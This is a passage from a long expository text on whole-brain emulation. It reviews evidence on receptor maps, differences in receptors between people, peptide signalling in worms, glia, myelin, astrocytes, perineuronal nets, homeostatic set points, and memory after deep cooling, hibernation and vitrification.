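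Other comparisons vary as widely. *Association of CNR1 gene and cannabinoid 1 receptor protein* reviews studies with correlations from −0.10 for the serotonin transporter to 0.99 for a glutamate receptor. Published values for 5-HT1A range from 0.75 to 0.95 even with the same RNA data, probably because the studies used different tracers and regions. *Gradients of neurotransmitter receptor expression in the macaque cortex* reports significant matches between human RNA and monkey receptors for several fast glutamate receptors, a group that matched poorly in the human comparison.

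RNA and protein levels can differ because, as with ion channels, the cell still has to make and deliver the protein, and a long-lived protein can accumulate from very little RNA. Also, a fast receptor consists of several subunits, each made from its own gene, so no single gene's RNA shows how many complete receptors a cell has. A slow receptor is usually a single protein from a single gene, as *Benchmarking macaque brain gene expression for horizontal and vertical translation* explains, which may be why all four good matches in the table are slow receptors. But four other slow receptors in the table match poorly, so coming from a single gene doesn't guarantee a good match.

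The protein may also be far from its RNA. Neurons that make serotonin have their cell bodies and the RNA for the serotonin transporter in the brainstem, but much of the transporter is on their axons in the cortex. Hansen and colleagues tested this explanation more generally by comparing each region's receptors and transporters with the RNA in regions connected to it. After they allowed for neighbouring regions tending to be alike, this improved the match only for a transporter for acetylcholine.

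Differences between donors were also a problem. The six people who supplied the RNA were not the people who had the PET scans, and genes with similar expression patterns in all six donors predicted receptor density much better than genes whose patterns varied.

The correlation of 0.88 means that regions of the average brain with more 5-HT1A RNA tend to have more 5-HT1A receptors. Even a correlation this high doesn't show that RNA can predict one person's receptors, because two people could share that pattern exactly while one had twice as many receptors everywhere. Researchers would have to measure both RNA and receptors in the same people to find out whether RNA predicts such a difference.

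Most human peptide receptors have no PET atlas to use instead. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization*, for example, estimates the distribution of four of them from the six donors' RNA. MOR is a peptide receptor, so its good match in the cortex is mildly encouraging for the rest.

### How much people differ

*Inter-individual variability of neurotransmitter receptor and transporter density in the human brain* (Hansen, Tuisku and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 receptors and transporters, using data from nearly 700 people. The coefficient of variation between people, calculated for each region, was generally around 0.2 in the cortex. It was about 0.4 for MOR and CB1, and above 0.5 for the fast glutamate receptor NMDA and two subunits of GABA-A. With a coefficient of 0.4, someone one standard deviation above the average has 2.3 times as many receptors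 as someone one standard deviation below it.

Many receptors varied as much between people as between regions of the cortex. Only three of the 16 maps varied significantly more between regions than between people in the cortex, compared with nine below it.

These figures mix real differences between people with measurement error. Two tracers for the serotonin transporter gave different amounts of variation, and the 5-HT1A figure comes from only eight people. For CB1, MOR and mGluR5, though, the pattern across regions was consistent from one study to the next, while the amounts differed between people. Hansen and colleagues suggest that each person may have their own overall level of these receptors. GABA-A subunits were less consistent in both pattern and amount, so the differences could come from noise or from people having different mixtures of subunits.

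Scanning the same people twice gives an estimate of the error. Kati Alakurtti and colleagues (2015) measured D2 receptors in seven men twice, five weeks apart. The two results typically differed by about 4 per cent in the striatum and by roughly 6 to 13 per cent in the cortex, where D2 receptors are scarce. The sample was small, but this suggests that a person's D2 level is fairly steady over a month, the period used earlier as the tolerance for a finished emulation.

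With an estimate of the error, a planner can calculate the benefit of scanning. Suppose a receptor has a coefficient of variation of 0.4 and a single scan has a typical error of 10 per cent. The variances add, so the real variance between people is

*0.4² − 0.1² = 0.15*

Filling in the population average would give an expected squared error of 0.15, while using the person's own scan would give 0.01, a 15-fold improvement. For a receptor with a coefficient of variation of 0.2, the improvement would be only threefold.

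If each person has an overall level, one scan could also correct an entire map:

*D(r) = k × A(r)*

Here *A(r)* is the atlas density in region *r*, *k* is this person's level relative to the average, and *D(r)* is the estimate for this person. This should work for CB1 and MOR, whose patterns are consistent, but it would work badly for the GABA-A subunits.

Some differences between people's receptors are inherited. In a small twin study, Lars Pinborg and colleagues (2008) found that identical twins had much more similar levels of the serotonin receptor 5-HT2A than non-identical twins did. People with a common variant of the MOR gene also tend to show less binding of the opioid tracer. A genome can therefore improve the first guess about a person's receptors, but it won't show how they have changed during that person's life.

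Drugs can change receptor levels. Jussi Hirvonen and colleagues (2012) found that people who smoked cannabis every day had about 20 per cent fewer available CB1 receptors in the cortex than people who did not. After about four weeks without the drug, their levels had largely recovered. Someone planning an emulation could treat a smoker's shortage as temporary. But if the smoker had used cannabis every day for thirty years and meant to continue, her usual temperament would be the one she had with fewer receptors, and the emulation should probably keep the lower level. A drug still in the brain during a scan also leads to an undercount, because it occupies receptors that the tracer would otherwise have reached.

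The effect of these differences on temperament is less clear. Antipsychotic drugs usually work when they block about 65 to 80 per cent of D2 receptors in the striatum, which shows that a large change matters. A natural difference of 20 per cent may matter much less, since a brain that has always had fewer receptors has had time to adjust. Studies linking receptor levels to personality have had mixed results. Jacqueline Borg and colleagues (2003) reported that men with fewer 5-HT1A receptors scored higher on a questionnaire about spirituality, but Hasse Karlsson and colleagues (2011) found no such link. Even so, reading the person's level is safer, because an error that many cells share won't cancel out.

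### What a regional average hides

Suppose a region has an average of 100 receptors of some kind per cell. Every cell could have 100, or one cell in ten could have 1,000 and the others none. The region would look the same on a PET scan in both cases, but the transmitter would affect every cell slightly in the first and a few cells strongly in the second.

A receptor's effect also depends on where it is. CB1 receptors are mostly on the ends of axons, where they reduce the release of other transmitters. Activating CB1 on an inhibitory neuron's axon reduces inhibition of the target cell, while activating it on an excitatory neuron's axon reduces the target's excitation. A map of CB1 density combines the receptors on both types of axon, even though their effects are opposite.

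Cell type can supply much of the receptor detail that a regional average leaves out. In the striatum, for example, a cell's type usually indicates whether it carries mostly D1 or mostly D2 dopamine receptors. A library of human cell types could list the receptors each type makes and where on the cell they sit. Modelers could then adjust the amounts to add up to the regional total measured in the person's scan.

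This would still not capture the variation between cells of the same type. Single-cell RNA measurements show which cell types make a receptor, but they are too noisy to show how many receptors a particular cell has. If the variation is random, its effects should mostly cancel, as they did for firing thresholds. But if learning sets receptor levels in individual cells, filling them in from general biology would erase what was learned. There is little evidence that slow receptors store detailed memories this way, but researchers have hardly any measurements from single human cells that could rule it out.

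### Signals outside the worm's wiring

Researchers know far more about slow signals in the roundworm. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the other neurons in the head. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

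The team then tried to predict these responses from the connectome. They estimated the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, inferred from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and let signals travel along every possible path in the model. Pairs with stronger predicted responses responded more on average. But the model's predictions of the size of each response were less accurate than assuming that every pair responded by the same amount. Many pairs with direct synapses showed no response at all. Adjusting the strengths and signs to fit the recordings improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

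The neuron AFD releases glutamate, which should inhibit its partner AIY, but it also releases a peptide that excites AIY, and the peptide's effect is stronger. A modeller who knew only about the synapse and its glutamate receptors would wrongly conclude that AFD inhibits AIY.

To test the role of signals outside synapses, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release dense-core vesicles. The mutants had fewer responding pairs, and their responses fitted the wiring somewhat better. Fifty-three pairs responded in normal worms but not in mutants, which makes them candidates for communicating entirely without synapses. For example, stimulating the neuron RID activated three kinds of neuron that it doesn't connect to directly, all of which have receptors for peptides that RID releases. Signals between the candidate pairs often arrived within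 a second, about as fast as those between other pairs.

Fifty-three pairs are only 4 per cent of those that responded. The true share is probably higher, because the test excluded pairs that use both synapses and peptides. The recorded signals may also not be typical, because the worms were immobilized and the engineered strain crawls much more slowly than normal worms.

Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues mapped the routes that peptides could take. They counted one neuron as connected to another if the first makes a peptide, the second makes a receptor that the peptide activates in laboratory tests, and both have fibres in the same bundle. They included 92 pairings of peptide and receptor genes.

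| Network in the worm | Share of possible connections that exist |
|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5% |
| Dopamine, serotonin and other monoamines | 2.4% |
| Peptides, within the same nerve bundle | 34% |
| Peptides, within the same region of the body | 44% |

Only about 5 per cent of the peptide connections within bundles join neurons that also share a chemical synapse. The network includes the CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred these routes mainly from gene expression, so the map shows which signals are possible, but not which ones the worm uses or how strong they are.

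Later work suggests that the wiring is more informative than the first comparison implied. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that could use only the connections in the connectome. The researchers fitted the strengths of those connections to part of the stimulation data. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the model predicted the remaining responses well, even between neurons that share no synapse, but did badly when the researchers scrambled the wiring. Andrew Leifer, who led the work at Princeton, concludes that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

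A good fit doesn't prove that the signals took those paths. If a peptide carries a signal from one neuron to another, the fitting process could reproduce it by strengthening a chain of synapses between them. The model would then be right about normal worms but wrong about worms given a drug that blocks the peptide, so it would be partly a simulation rather than an emulation. Researchers could test for this by fitting the model to normal worms, removing the peptide signals from it, and comparing the result with the mutants. The fit also required thousands of controlled stimulations, which nobody can perform neuron by neuron in a human brain.

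Peptide routes may be easier to fill in than these results suggest. The worm map required only the position of each neuron and a list of the genes it uses, not measurements of peptides in transit. For a human brain, the wiring scan would give the positions and a library of cell types would give the genes. Modellers would also need to know how far each peptide travels, because a peptide can drift across much of a worm's head, but the same distance would cover only a tiny part of a human brain. The library would supply only typical amounts of peptide, so how a person differs from them would still have to be measured from samples.

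### Which parts to read

| Quantity | Level of detail | Where its value should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that release dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline | Every cell | The wiring scan: number of cells and the area each axon covers |
| Which slow receptors and peptides a cell makes, and where on the cell the receptors sit | Cell type | Filled in from human tissue |
| Overall level of each slow receptor and transporter | Region | Read by PET or from tissue samples, then shared out by cell type |
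| Subunits of fast receptors | Cell type within each region | Sampled; population averages are unreliable |
| Peptide routes | Pairs of nearby cells | Calculated from cell positions and types |
| Receptor changes caused by recent drug use | Region | Corrected using the person's drug history, unless the use is lifelong |

The neurons in the first row need individual attention because there are so few of them. The brain's main source of noradrenaline has only tens of thousands of cells, and their axons reach most of the cortex, so a miscount would affect nearly the whole emulation. The exact position of each release point probably matters less, since noradrenaline spreads after release.

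PET must be done while the person is alive, preferably before a final illness or its treatment alters the receptors. The usual limit on tracers protects people from cancers that take years to develop, so doctors might reasonably relax it for someone close to death. Autoradiography can be done after death, but Zilles and Palomero-Gallagher used frozen, unfixed tissue, and a wiring scan normally needs chemically fixed tissue. A team that wanted both would have to set aside small pieces of brain before fixing the rest, and would lose the wiring in those pieces.

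## Glia, extracellular matrix and homeostatic set points

Some of the receptors that a PET scan detects are on glia. Astrocytes respond to noradrenaline and glutamate, and in turn affect nearby neurons. Anyone planning an emulation has to find out which of these effects it needs to include, and whether glia differ between people in ways that matter to it.

### Clearing up after neurons

Each spike releases a little potassium into the narrow gap between cells. Astrocytes take it up and pass it on to one another. If it built up, neurons would fire too easily, because potassium would leave them less readily. The voltage at which potassium stops flowing across a membrane is, at body temperature,

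*E = 26.7 × ln(K outside / K inside)* millivolts

With typical potassium concentrations of 3 mM outside the cell and 140 mM inside, potassium's equilibrium potential, *E*, is about −103 mV. Doubling the outside concentration raises it to −84 mV. The cell's resting voltage changes less because other ions also cross the membrane, but a shift of a few millivolts can be enough to make a cell fire.

Astrocytes also remove most of the glutamate that synapses release, within milliseconds, which stops it from spreading to neighbouring synapses. A model could treat both kinds of clearance as perfect and leave astrocytes out, but it would be wrong when a region was so active that clearance fell behind, as in a seizure.

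Nothing suggests that clearance stores information specific to a person, so standard rates should be enough. The wiring scan can show how closely an astrocyte wraps each synapse. It is less reliable for the gaps between cells because ordinary chemical fixation shrinks them.

### Myelin and signal delays

Oligodendrocytes affect when signals arrive. A spike that travels 10 centimetres takes 20 milliseconds at 5 metres a second and 16.7 milliseconds at 6 metres a second. The difference is a sixth of a cycle in a 50-hertz brain rhythm, which could make a spike miss the moment when the receiving cell is most responsive.

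Myelin covers an axon in separate sheaths, with short bare gaps between them called nodes, where ion channels renew the spike. *A computational roadmap to activity-dependent myelination* (Nguyen and Lefebvre, 2026) reviews models of how this structure determines the speed of spikes along the axon. In one model, changing the length of the nodes could raise the speed by up to 20 per cent in a rat's optic nerve, and by more in its cortex. Lengthening a node slows spikes if its number of channels stays fixed, but if the number grows with the node, spikes travel fastest at some intermediate length. An electron microscope can measure the node but doesn't count its channels, so one image is compatible with several speeds.

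The order of the sheaths also matters. In another model, an axon that alternated repeatedly between short and long sheaths conducted more slowly than one with the same sheaths sorted by length. A scan should therefore record the sequence of sheaths along each axon as well as the fraction covered. Converting that sequence into a delay will require better models, because most myelinated fibres in the human brain are thinner than a micrometre, and some standard models are less accurate at that size.

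### Learning without new myelin

Adult brains keep making myelin. Researchers can stop this in mice, while leaving the existing myelin in place, by deleting the gene *Myrf* from the cells that would become oligodendrocytes.

Pan, Mayoral and colleagues (2020), in *Preservation of a remote fear memory requires new myelin formation*, used this method before giving mice shocks in a cage. A day later, the engineered mice froze as much as normal ones. After 30 days, the share of the test they spent frozen was 24 percentage points lower than in normal mice (plausible range 9 to 40 points, 11 mice per group). They froze readily again after fresh shocks, so they could still learn and show fear. In normal mice, a drug that promotes myelin kept the fear strong for longer but also made them more fearful in a similar cage.

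The evidence from other kinds of memory is more complicated. Steadman and colleagues (2019), in *Disruption of Oligodendrogenesis Impairs Memory Consolidation in Adult Mice*, found that mice made more new myelin after learning a water maze. Mice that couldn't make new myelin searched less selectively for the platform 28 days after training, according to the review *Oligodendroglia are emerging players in several forms of learning and memory*. Steadman's team suspects that small timing errors uncouple the rhythms of the hippocampus and the frontal cortex.

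*Forelimb Motor Learning and Memory Consolidation Drives Distinct Oligodendrocyte Plasticity* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that blocking the formation of new oligodendrocytes before training made mice better at learning to reach for food pellets, while blocking it after training made them worse at the skill later. More new myelin is therefore not always an advantage.

Evidence that myelin explains differences between individuals is mixed. *Oligodendrocyte dynamics dictate cognitive performance outcomes of working memory training in mice* reports a strong correlation between a mouse's score in a maze and the number of new oligodendrocytes it made during training. *Microglia regulate central nervous system myelin growth and integrity* found no association between a mouse's number of myelinated axons and how well it relearned a task after the rules changed. In that study, mice without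 microglia also learned largely normally but, unlike normal mice, did not add myelinated axons afterwards.

None of these experiments shows that myelin itself stores a memory. Deleting *Myrf* stops new myelin from forming throughout the brain, so it can't show whether sheaths on particular axons matter. Pan and colleagues also found almost no new myelin after a week, and clear increases only after two to four weeks, so something else must have held the fear memory until then. The new myelin may have helped the frontal cortex take over recall. To test whether myelin stores the memory, researchers could wait a month and then strip the new sheaths only from axons that had been active during learning.

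A planner doesn't need to wait for that experiment, because an electron microscope scan of the wiring will record myelin anyway, as dark rings around axons.

### Astrocytes and recall

In 2024 Michael Williamson, Benjamin Deneen and colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine reported that some astrocytes are linked to particular memories. According to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall*, they gave mice foot shocks and looked for c-FOS, a protein that marks recently active cells. Ninety minutes after the shocks, 2 to 3 per cent of astrocytes in the hippocampus contained it. The team engineered these astrocytes so that a drug could activate them. When the drug activated them, the mice froze in a cage where they had never been shocked. Activating other astrocytes had no effect.

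The team then deleted a gene called *NFIA* from the astrocytes linked to the memory, and the mice no longer recalled their fear. They still recalled it when the team directly activated the engram neurons. The neurons had evidently kept the memory, but the altered astrocytes had blocked normal access to it. If human astrocytes work the same way, an emulation that copied the neurons but used standard astrocytes could contain memories that it couldn't recall.

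Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025), in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, tagged active astrocytes across the whole mouse brain and found a different pattern. In mice already used to the cage, shocks barely raised the number of active astrocytes, but returning to the cage the next day raised it sharply. Shocks in an unfamiliar cage did activate many astrocytes, including some in the hippocampus, so novelty may explain part of the response in the Baylor mice.

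After the shocks, astrocytes in the amygdala roughly doubled their expression of a gene for one noradrenaline receptor. Expression stayed high for three days and was back to normal by day 14. When Dewa and colleagues weakened signalling in the astrocytes that were active at the first recall, the mice froze less at the second. They concluded that the astrocytes help to stabilize a memory but probably don't encode the experience, partly because the first recall was normal. The normal first recall is weak evidence here, because the team used that recall to tag the cells and could only disrupt them afterwards.

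In a better test, researchers gave mice extra receptors on their astrocytes before training. After a single shock, these mice froze no more than controls at the first recall but froze more at the second. The extra receptors seem to have strengthened the memory only after the mice had recalled it once.

Astrocytes may matter more for temperament. After three shocks, mice whose astrocytes had extra receptors for adrenaline-like signals also froze more than controls in a different, harmless cage. Ciaran Murphy-Royal's group did the opposite experiment, reducing these receptors on astrocytes in the amygdala. Those mice walked to the edge of a raised platform and peered over, according to Brzostowicki (2026), *Are parts of the memory trace found in the 'astroengram?'*. Each experiment changed many astrocytes in the same direction. If people naturally differ in this way, filling in receptor levels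 from population averages could make an emulation bolder or more anxious than the original person.

Researchers still disagree about whether astrocytes store memories. Marta Navarrete of the Cajal Neuroscience Center thinks they meet the usual tests for an engram. Her group tagged astrocytes in a reward region while mice learned to find sugar water. Reactivating those cells strengthened each mouse's preference for one of two dispensers, and silencing them weakened it. Jun Nagai, whose laboratory did the work on noradrenaline receptors, told Brzostowicki that it is "too early to say astrocytes are part of the engram". Nobody has activated the astrocytes involved in a memory while silencing its neurons to see whether the animal still recalls it. Murphy-Royal expects the animal would not, because the astrocytes would have no working neurons to act on.

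### Nets around neurons

Perineuronal nets are meshes of proteins and sugar chains that surround some neurons, especially the inhibitory Pvalb cells. The nets have holes where synapses reach the cell. *Substance P and pain chronicity* cites a proposal by the chemist Roger Tsien that the pattern of holes stores very long-term memories. If he is right, a scan must read the pattern around every cell that has a net, which would probably require an extra label.

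The effect of dissolving the nets with an enzyme depends on the timing. Normally, playing a tone many times without a shock suppresses an adult mouse's learned fear of the tone but doesn't erase it. *Perineuronal Nets in the CNS* describes experiments in which this treatment did erase the memory, as it does in very young animals, if experimenters dissolved the nets before the fear training but not if they dissolved them afterward. That is hard to reconcile with storage in the holes, because destroying the pattern after training should have destroyed the memory.

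The evidence is more favourable for much older memories, though, which are the ones Tsien's proposal concerns. In rats, dissolving nets in part of the visual cortex disrupted recall of an old fear memory but spared a recent one, according to *The potential of memory enhancement through modulation of perineuronal nets*. But the nets also affect how Pvalb cells fire, so the old memory may have been intact but hard to recall. Researchers could let the nets grow back and test the rats again. If the memory returned, the lost pattern of holes was probably not its only store.

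The enzyme also digests the looser matrix between cells, which could have caused some of these effects. Poli, Viglione and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1*, avoided this problem by using mice that lack a protein needed to hold the nets together. Fear memories in these mice could also be erased. So far, it seems more likely that the nets protect memories than that they store them. An emulation with the wrong nets might overwrite its memories too easily.

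### How a neuron returns to its set point

Neurons also adjust themselves. A cell that has fired unusually little for a day or two becomes more responsive, and one that has fired unusually often becomes less so. This is homeostatic plasticity, and it probably works as follows:

1. Each spike lets calcium into the cell, so the average calcium level follows the recent firing rate.
2. Enzymes sensitive to calcium trigger no change when the rate is at the cell's set point, and trigger opposite changes when it is above or below.
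3. If the rate is too low, the cell adds receptors to its excitatory synapses or alters its ion channels so that it fires more easily. If the rate is too high, it does the reverse.
4. The firing rate moves towards the set point, calcium follows, and the adjustment stops.

When a cell multiplies the strength of all its excitatory synapses by the same factor, neuroscientists call it synaptic scaling. It takes hours to days in rodents, according to *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*. A simple rule for it is

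*w(t+1) = w(t) × [1 + η × (r₀ − r(t)) / r₀]*

Here *w(t)* is the strength of a synapse on day *t*, *r(t)* is the cell's firing rate, *r₀* is its set point, and *η* is the speed of the correction.

Suppose a neuron has a set point of 5 spikes a second, its rate is proportional to its total input, and *η* is 0.5. If it loses half its input, its rate drops to 2.5. The shortfall is half the set point, so on the first day every remaining synapse becomes 25 per cent stronger and the rate rises to 3.1. Over the next three days the rate reaches 3.7, 4.2 and 4.5. By the time the rate is back at 5, every remaining synapse has doubled in strength.

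Homeostatic correction preserves the learned relative strengths of a cell's synapses only if it multiplies them all by the same factor. For example, doubling two synapses of 0.2 and 0.6 mV brings them to 0.4 and 1.2 mV, so one is still three times as strong as the other. Adding 0.4 mV to each would instead bring them to 0.6 and 1.0 mV, reducing the ratio to about 1.7.

### After an eye closes

Researchers usually test homeostasis in living animals by depriving the visual cortex of input. Keith Hengen and colleagues recorded from neurons in young rats before and after closing the eye that gave those neurons their input. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* describes how average firing fell sharply and then recovered while the eye was still closed, with individual neurons returning to their own earlier rates. A neuron can therefore have its own set point, and an emulation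 that gave every cell of a type the same one would be wrong about many of them.

Recovery is less complete in adults. In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) followed individual cells in adult mice after removing an eye. Only a fraction of the excitatory neurons recovered their activity, and the inhibitory neurons did not recover at all. The excitatory cells that recovered had tended to be active together before the eye was removed. An emulation that returned every cell to its old rate would therefore recover more fully than a real adult brain.

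Some cells become harder to excite when their input is reduced, which is the opposite of a homeostatic response. *Visual activity enhances neuronal excitability in thalamic relay neurons* reports on rats that had one eye kept closed for ten days, starting just before their eyes would have opened. Neurons that relay signals from the closed eye to the cortex needed 82 picoamperes of current to fire, compared with 51 for those serving the open eye.

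Little is known about what determines a set point. *Input-Independent Homeostasis of Developing Thalamocortical Activity* suggests that in the developing visual system it is set within the thalamus and cortex rather than by activity from the eye, which would make it easier to fill in from general biology. Genes can shift firing rates considerably. In slices of mouse visual cortex, deleting the gene *Rem2* from some neurons raised their spontaneous rate from 0.15 to 0.52 spikes a second, according to *Rem2 stabilizes intrinsic excitability and spontaneous firing in visual circuits*. Ordinary genetic differences between people must usually have much smaller effects, but they would apply to every cell that uses the affected gene.

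### Tuning values that nobody read

Homeostasis appeals to modellers because one rule could adjust a vast number of values at once. Suppose the conversion from synapse size to strength is 20 per cent too high for all of a cell's excitatory synapses, so the emulated cell fires at 6 spikes a second instead of 5. The rule then reduces the strength of every synapse by a sixth, which corrects the error exactly without the modeller having to know about it. Living brains presumably rely on the same process to keep working while their proteins wear out and their synapses form and disappear.

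The rule can't supply the differences between synapses. A set point fixes only one number per neuron, and very many combinations of synapse strengths would satisfy it, so this is another case of degeneracy. In the example of the brother's name, using type averages reduced the memory's signal to zero, and multiplying the strengths by any factor would not restore it.

A wrong set point is worse than no homeostatic rule, because it can damage values that the scan read correctly. Suppose learning has left one cell firing at 8 spikes a second and another of the same type at 2. If the emulation gives both cells the type's average of 5 as their set point, the first cell's synapses shrink by more than a third and the second's become 2.5 times as strong. The emulation might seem right on its first day but lose the learned difference over the following week.

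Missing input causes a similar problem. If an emulation runs for a few weeks without eyes, the rule will strengthen the remaining inputs to its visual cortex. In the earlier example, those inputs doubled in strength, which brought the cell back to 5 spikes a second. Restoring the lost input at its original strength would add another 2.5, so the cell would fire at 7.5 spikes a second, one and a half times its set point. Modellers should therefore give the emulation realistic senses and a body before they switch the rule on.

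Modellers can use homeostasis more cautiously by correcting each cell type as a group. If the two cells start at 9.6 and 2.4 spikes a second because of the same 20 per cent error, their average is 6. Multiplying the synapses of both by 5/6 brings the average to 5 and restores the original rates of 8 and 2. This preserves differences between cells but removes any shift shared by all of the person's cells of that type. To keep such a shift, the modellers would need activity recordings from at least a sample of the person's cells. They would also need to correct inhibitory cells separately, because an error in their firing would change the rates of all the cells they inhibit.

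| Quantity | Where its value should come from |
|---|---|
| Clearance of potassium and glutamate | Filled in by region and type of astrocyte |
| Contact between astrocytes and synapses | The wiring scan, corrected for shrinkage |
| Noradrenaline receptors on astrocytes | Sampled in the person, above all in the amygdala |
| Changes in astrocytes linked to a memory | Unknown; preserve their proteins until someone shows whether recall of old memories needs them |
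| Myelin sheaths and nodes | The wiring scan, with speeds calibrated on human tissue |
| Perineuronal nets | Filled in by cell type and checked on a sample; read in full if old memories prove to depend on the holes |
| Set points | Human averages for each type, shifted to match a sample of the person's cells; differences between cells kept as the scan implies |

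## Body physiology and ongoing brain activity

A living brain's state just before preservation includes its momentary activity, its slow conditions and the levels of sugar and oxygen in its blood. Momentary activity means the neurons' voltages, the many spikes travelling along axons and the released transmitter, which change within milliseconds or seconds. Slow conditions, such as hormone levels, temperature, the body clock and the need for sleep, affect the whole brain for hours or longer. The body supplies the input that keeps the brain's activity going.

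Nobody could read momentary activity throughout a human brain, because that would require measuring billions of cells within the same few milliseconds. If memories depended on this activity, a scan of a preserved brain could never recover them. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 15.2 per cent of respondents thought reading a memory might require measurements of chemical and electrical gradients. Many more chose recordings of changing activity, but some may have wanted these recordings to learn how cells respond, rather than to copy the brain's activity at one instant.

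### Silencing the brain by cooling

Surgeons sometimes deliberately stop a patient's brain activity. To repair the aorta where it arches above the heart, they may have to stop the blood flow, which would damage a warm brain within minutes, so they cool the patient first. This procedure is called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. According to *Neurological complications post aortic arch surgery*, each degree of cooling between 37 and 27 °C reduces the brain's oxygen use by 6 to 7 per cent, so cooling by ten degrees roughly halves it.

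Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, recorded brain waves from 109 patients during cooling. On average, the waves broke up into bursts separated by flat stretches at about 24 °C and stopped at about 18 °C. Patients varied widely, and the waves had stopped in only 60 per cent of them by 18 °C or after 30 minutes of cooling. The only certain predictors that the waves had stopped were a temperature below 12.5 °C and more than 50 minutes of cooling.

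Some brain activity may continue after blood stops circulating. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, obtained usable scalp recordings from nine patients, three of whom had slow waves during the arrest. Those three patients' recordings were flat just before and just after the arrest, so the waves could have been interference. Some neurons may also still be firing when a recording is flat, because scalp electrodes detect only the combined activity of large groups of cells.

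Patients generally wake up from deep hypothermic circulatory arrest as themselves. In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues sent questionnaires to 45 people with mentally demanding jobs who had undergone the procedure, and 29 replied. Their circulation had stopped for 17 to 54 minutes. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change" since before surgery, the patients' answers averaged 3.01, and those of people close to them, usually a spouse, averaged 3.00. A questionnaire can miss subtle losses, and patients who were doing badly may not have replied, but a spouse would notice if the patient had forgotten their life together.

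Formal tests detect more problems. Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, tested 170 patients four weeks after surgery. About 40 per cent had declined by at least one standard deviation in at least one of five areas of thinking, and the rate was similar for patients cooled to below 20 °C and those cooled to between 24 and 28 °C. Some of these declines could be measurement error. If scores in each area correlated at 0.8 between two sessions and the errors were independent, about a quarter of patients would appear to decline that much in at least one area by chance alone.

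Surgery itself may explain some of the rest. Chau, Friedman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, found deficits in 11 of 29 patients whose circulation had been stopped and in 13 of 33 whose circulation had not. Long arrests do seem to carry a risk, since Reich, Uysal and colleagues (1999), in *Neuropsychologic outcome after deep hypothermic circulatory arrest in adults*, linked arrests of 25 minutes or more to later problems with memory and fine movement. These memory tests usually ask people to learn new words or pictures, so a low score doesn't mean that old memories are lost.

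In *Learning and memory is preserved after induced asanguineous hyperkalemic hypothermic arrest*, Alam, Bowyer and colleagues tested an existing memory directly. They trained four pigs to find food in colour-coded boxes, then cut each pig's aorta, infused a cold organ-preserving solution and kept the pig at 10 °C for an hour while a pump maintained a low flow. All four pigs remembered the task afterwards.

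Whatever a person was thinking when their brain activity stopped is presumably lost. That loss is far smaller than the month's worth of change allowed for a finished emulation.

### Anaesthesia and seizures

General anaesthesia disrupts the brain's activity without stopping it. *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* (2021) describes 30 healthy volunteers who spent three hours under anaesthesia. Their mental abilities returned gradually, starting with executive functions such as abstract reasoning, and nobody had to restore their earlier pattern of brain activity.

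Electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression, disrupts brain activity more violently. Doctors pass a current through an anaesthetized patient's head to trigger a seizure, in which neurons across the brain fire in abnormal synchrony. Patients still know who they are, but many lose some memories. *Retrograde amnesia following electroconvulsive therapy for depression* (Jelovac, Landau and colleagues, 2025) found that treated patients recalled fewer personal memories than similar patients who had never had the treatment. Researchers still dispute whether the loss is permanent, according to *Autobiographical memory after electroconvulsive therapy* (Mathiassen, Semkovska and colleagues, 2026).

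Cooling stops brain activity more completely than seizures do, yet it seems to spare old memories. This memory loss is therefore more likely due to something else that seizures do, such as altering synapses, and doesn't show that activity had been storing the memories.

### Hibernation and vitrification

Hibernating animals go with very little brain activity for much longer than any surgical patient does. Beauvieux, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Memory on ice*, taught ten wild ground squirrels to escape from a maze and tested them again after nine months of hibernation. In the first retest they escaped in about 17 seconds, compared with 243 seconds on their first attempt the year before. Squirrels that had never seen the maze took about 736 seconds.

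Hill (2026), in *Effects of natural deep hypothermia on cognitive abilities in mammals*, counts eight experiments that found no memory loss after hibernation and five that found some impairment. In one study, European ground squirrels still recognized their companions after hibernating, but they did worse in a maze and on a lever task than squirrels kept too warm to hibernate. Hibernation also shrinks synapses and lasts for months, so something other than the lack of brain activity could cause the forgetting.

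One experiment also stopped the movement of molecules. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) soaked slices of mouse hippocampus in antifreeze chemicals and cooled them so fast that the water in them became a glass instead of ice. They stored the slices at −150 °C or below for up to seven days. After rewarming, neurons received spontaneous signals as often as in fresh slices.

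Intense stimulation could also still strengthen the synapses. Responses rose to 138 per cent of their starting level, compared with 158 per cent in fresh slices, a difference that could be due to chance. But one type of neuron had become harder to excite, and some of its synapses facilitated less.

The team also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull. Only about one attempt in three produced usable tissue, which they tested in slices. The experiment shows that hippocampal neurons can start signalling again after a complete stop. It can't show whether a memory survived, because the team did not revive any mice.

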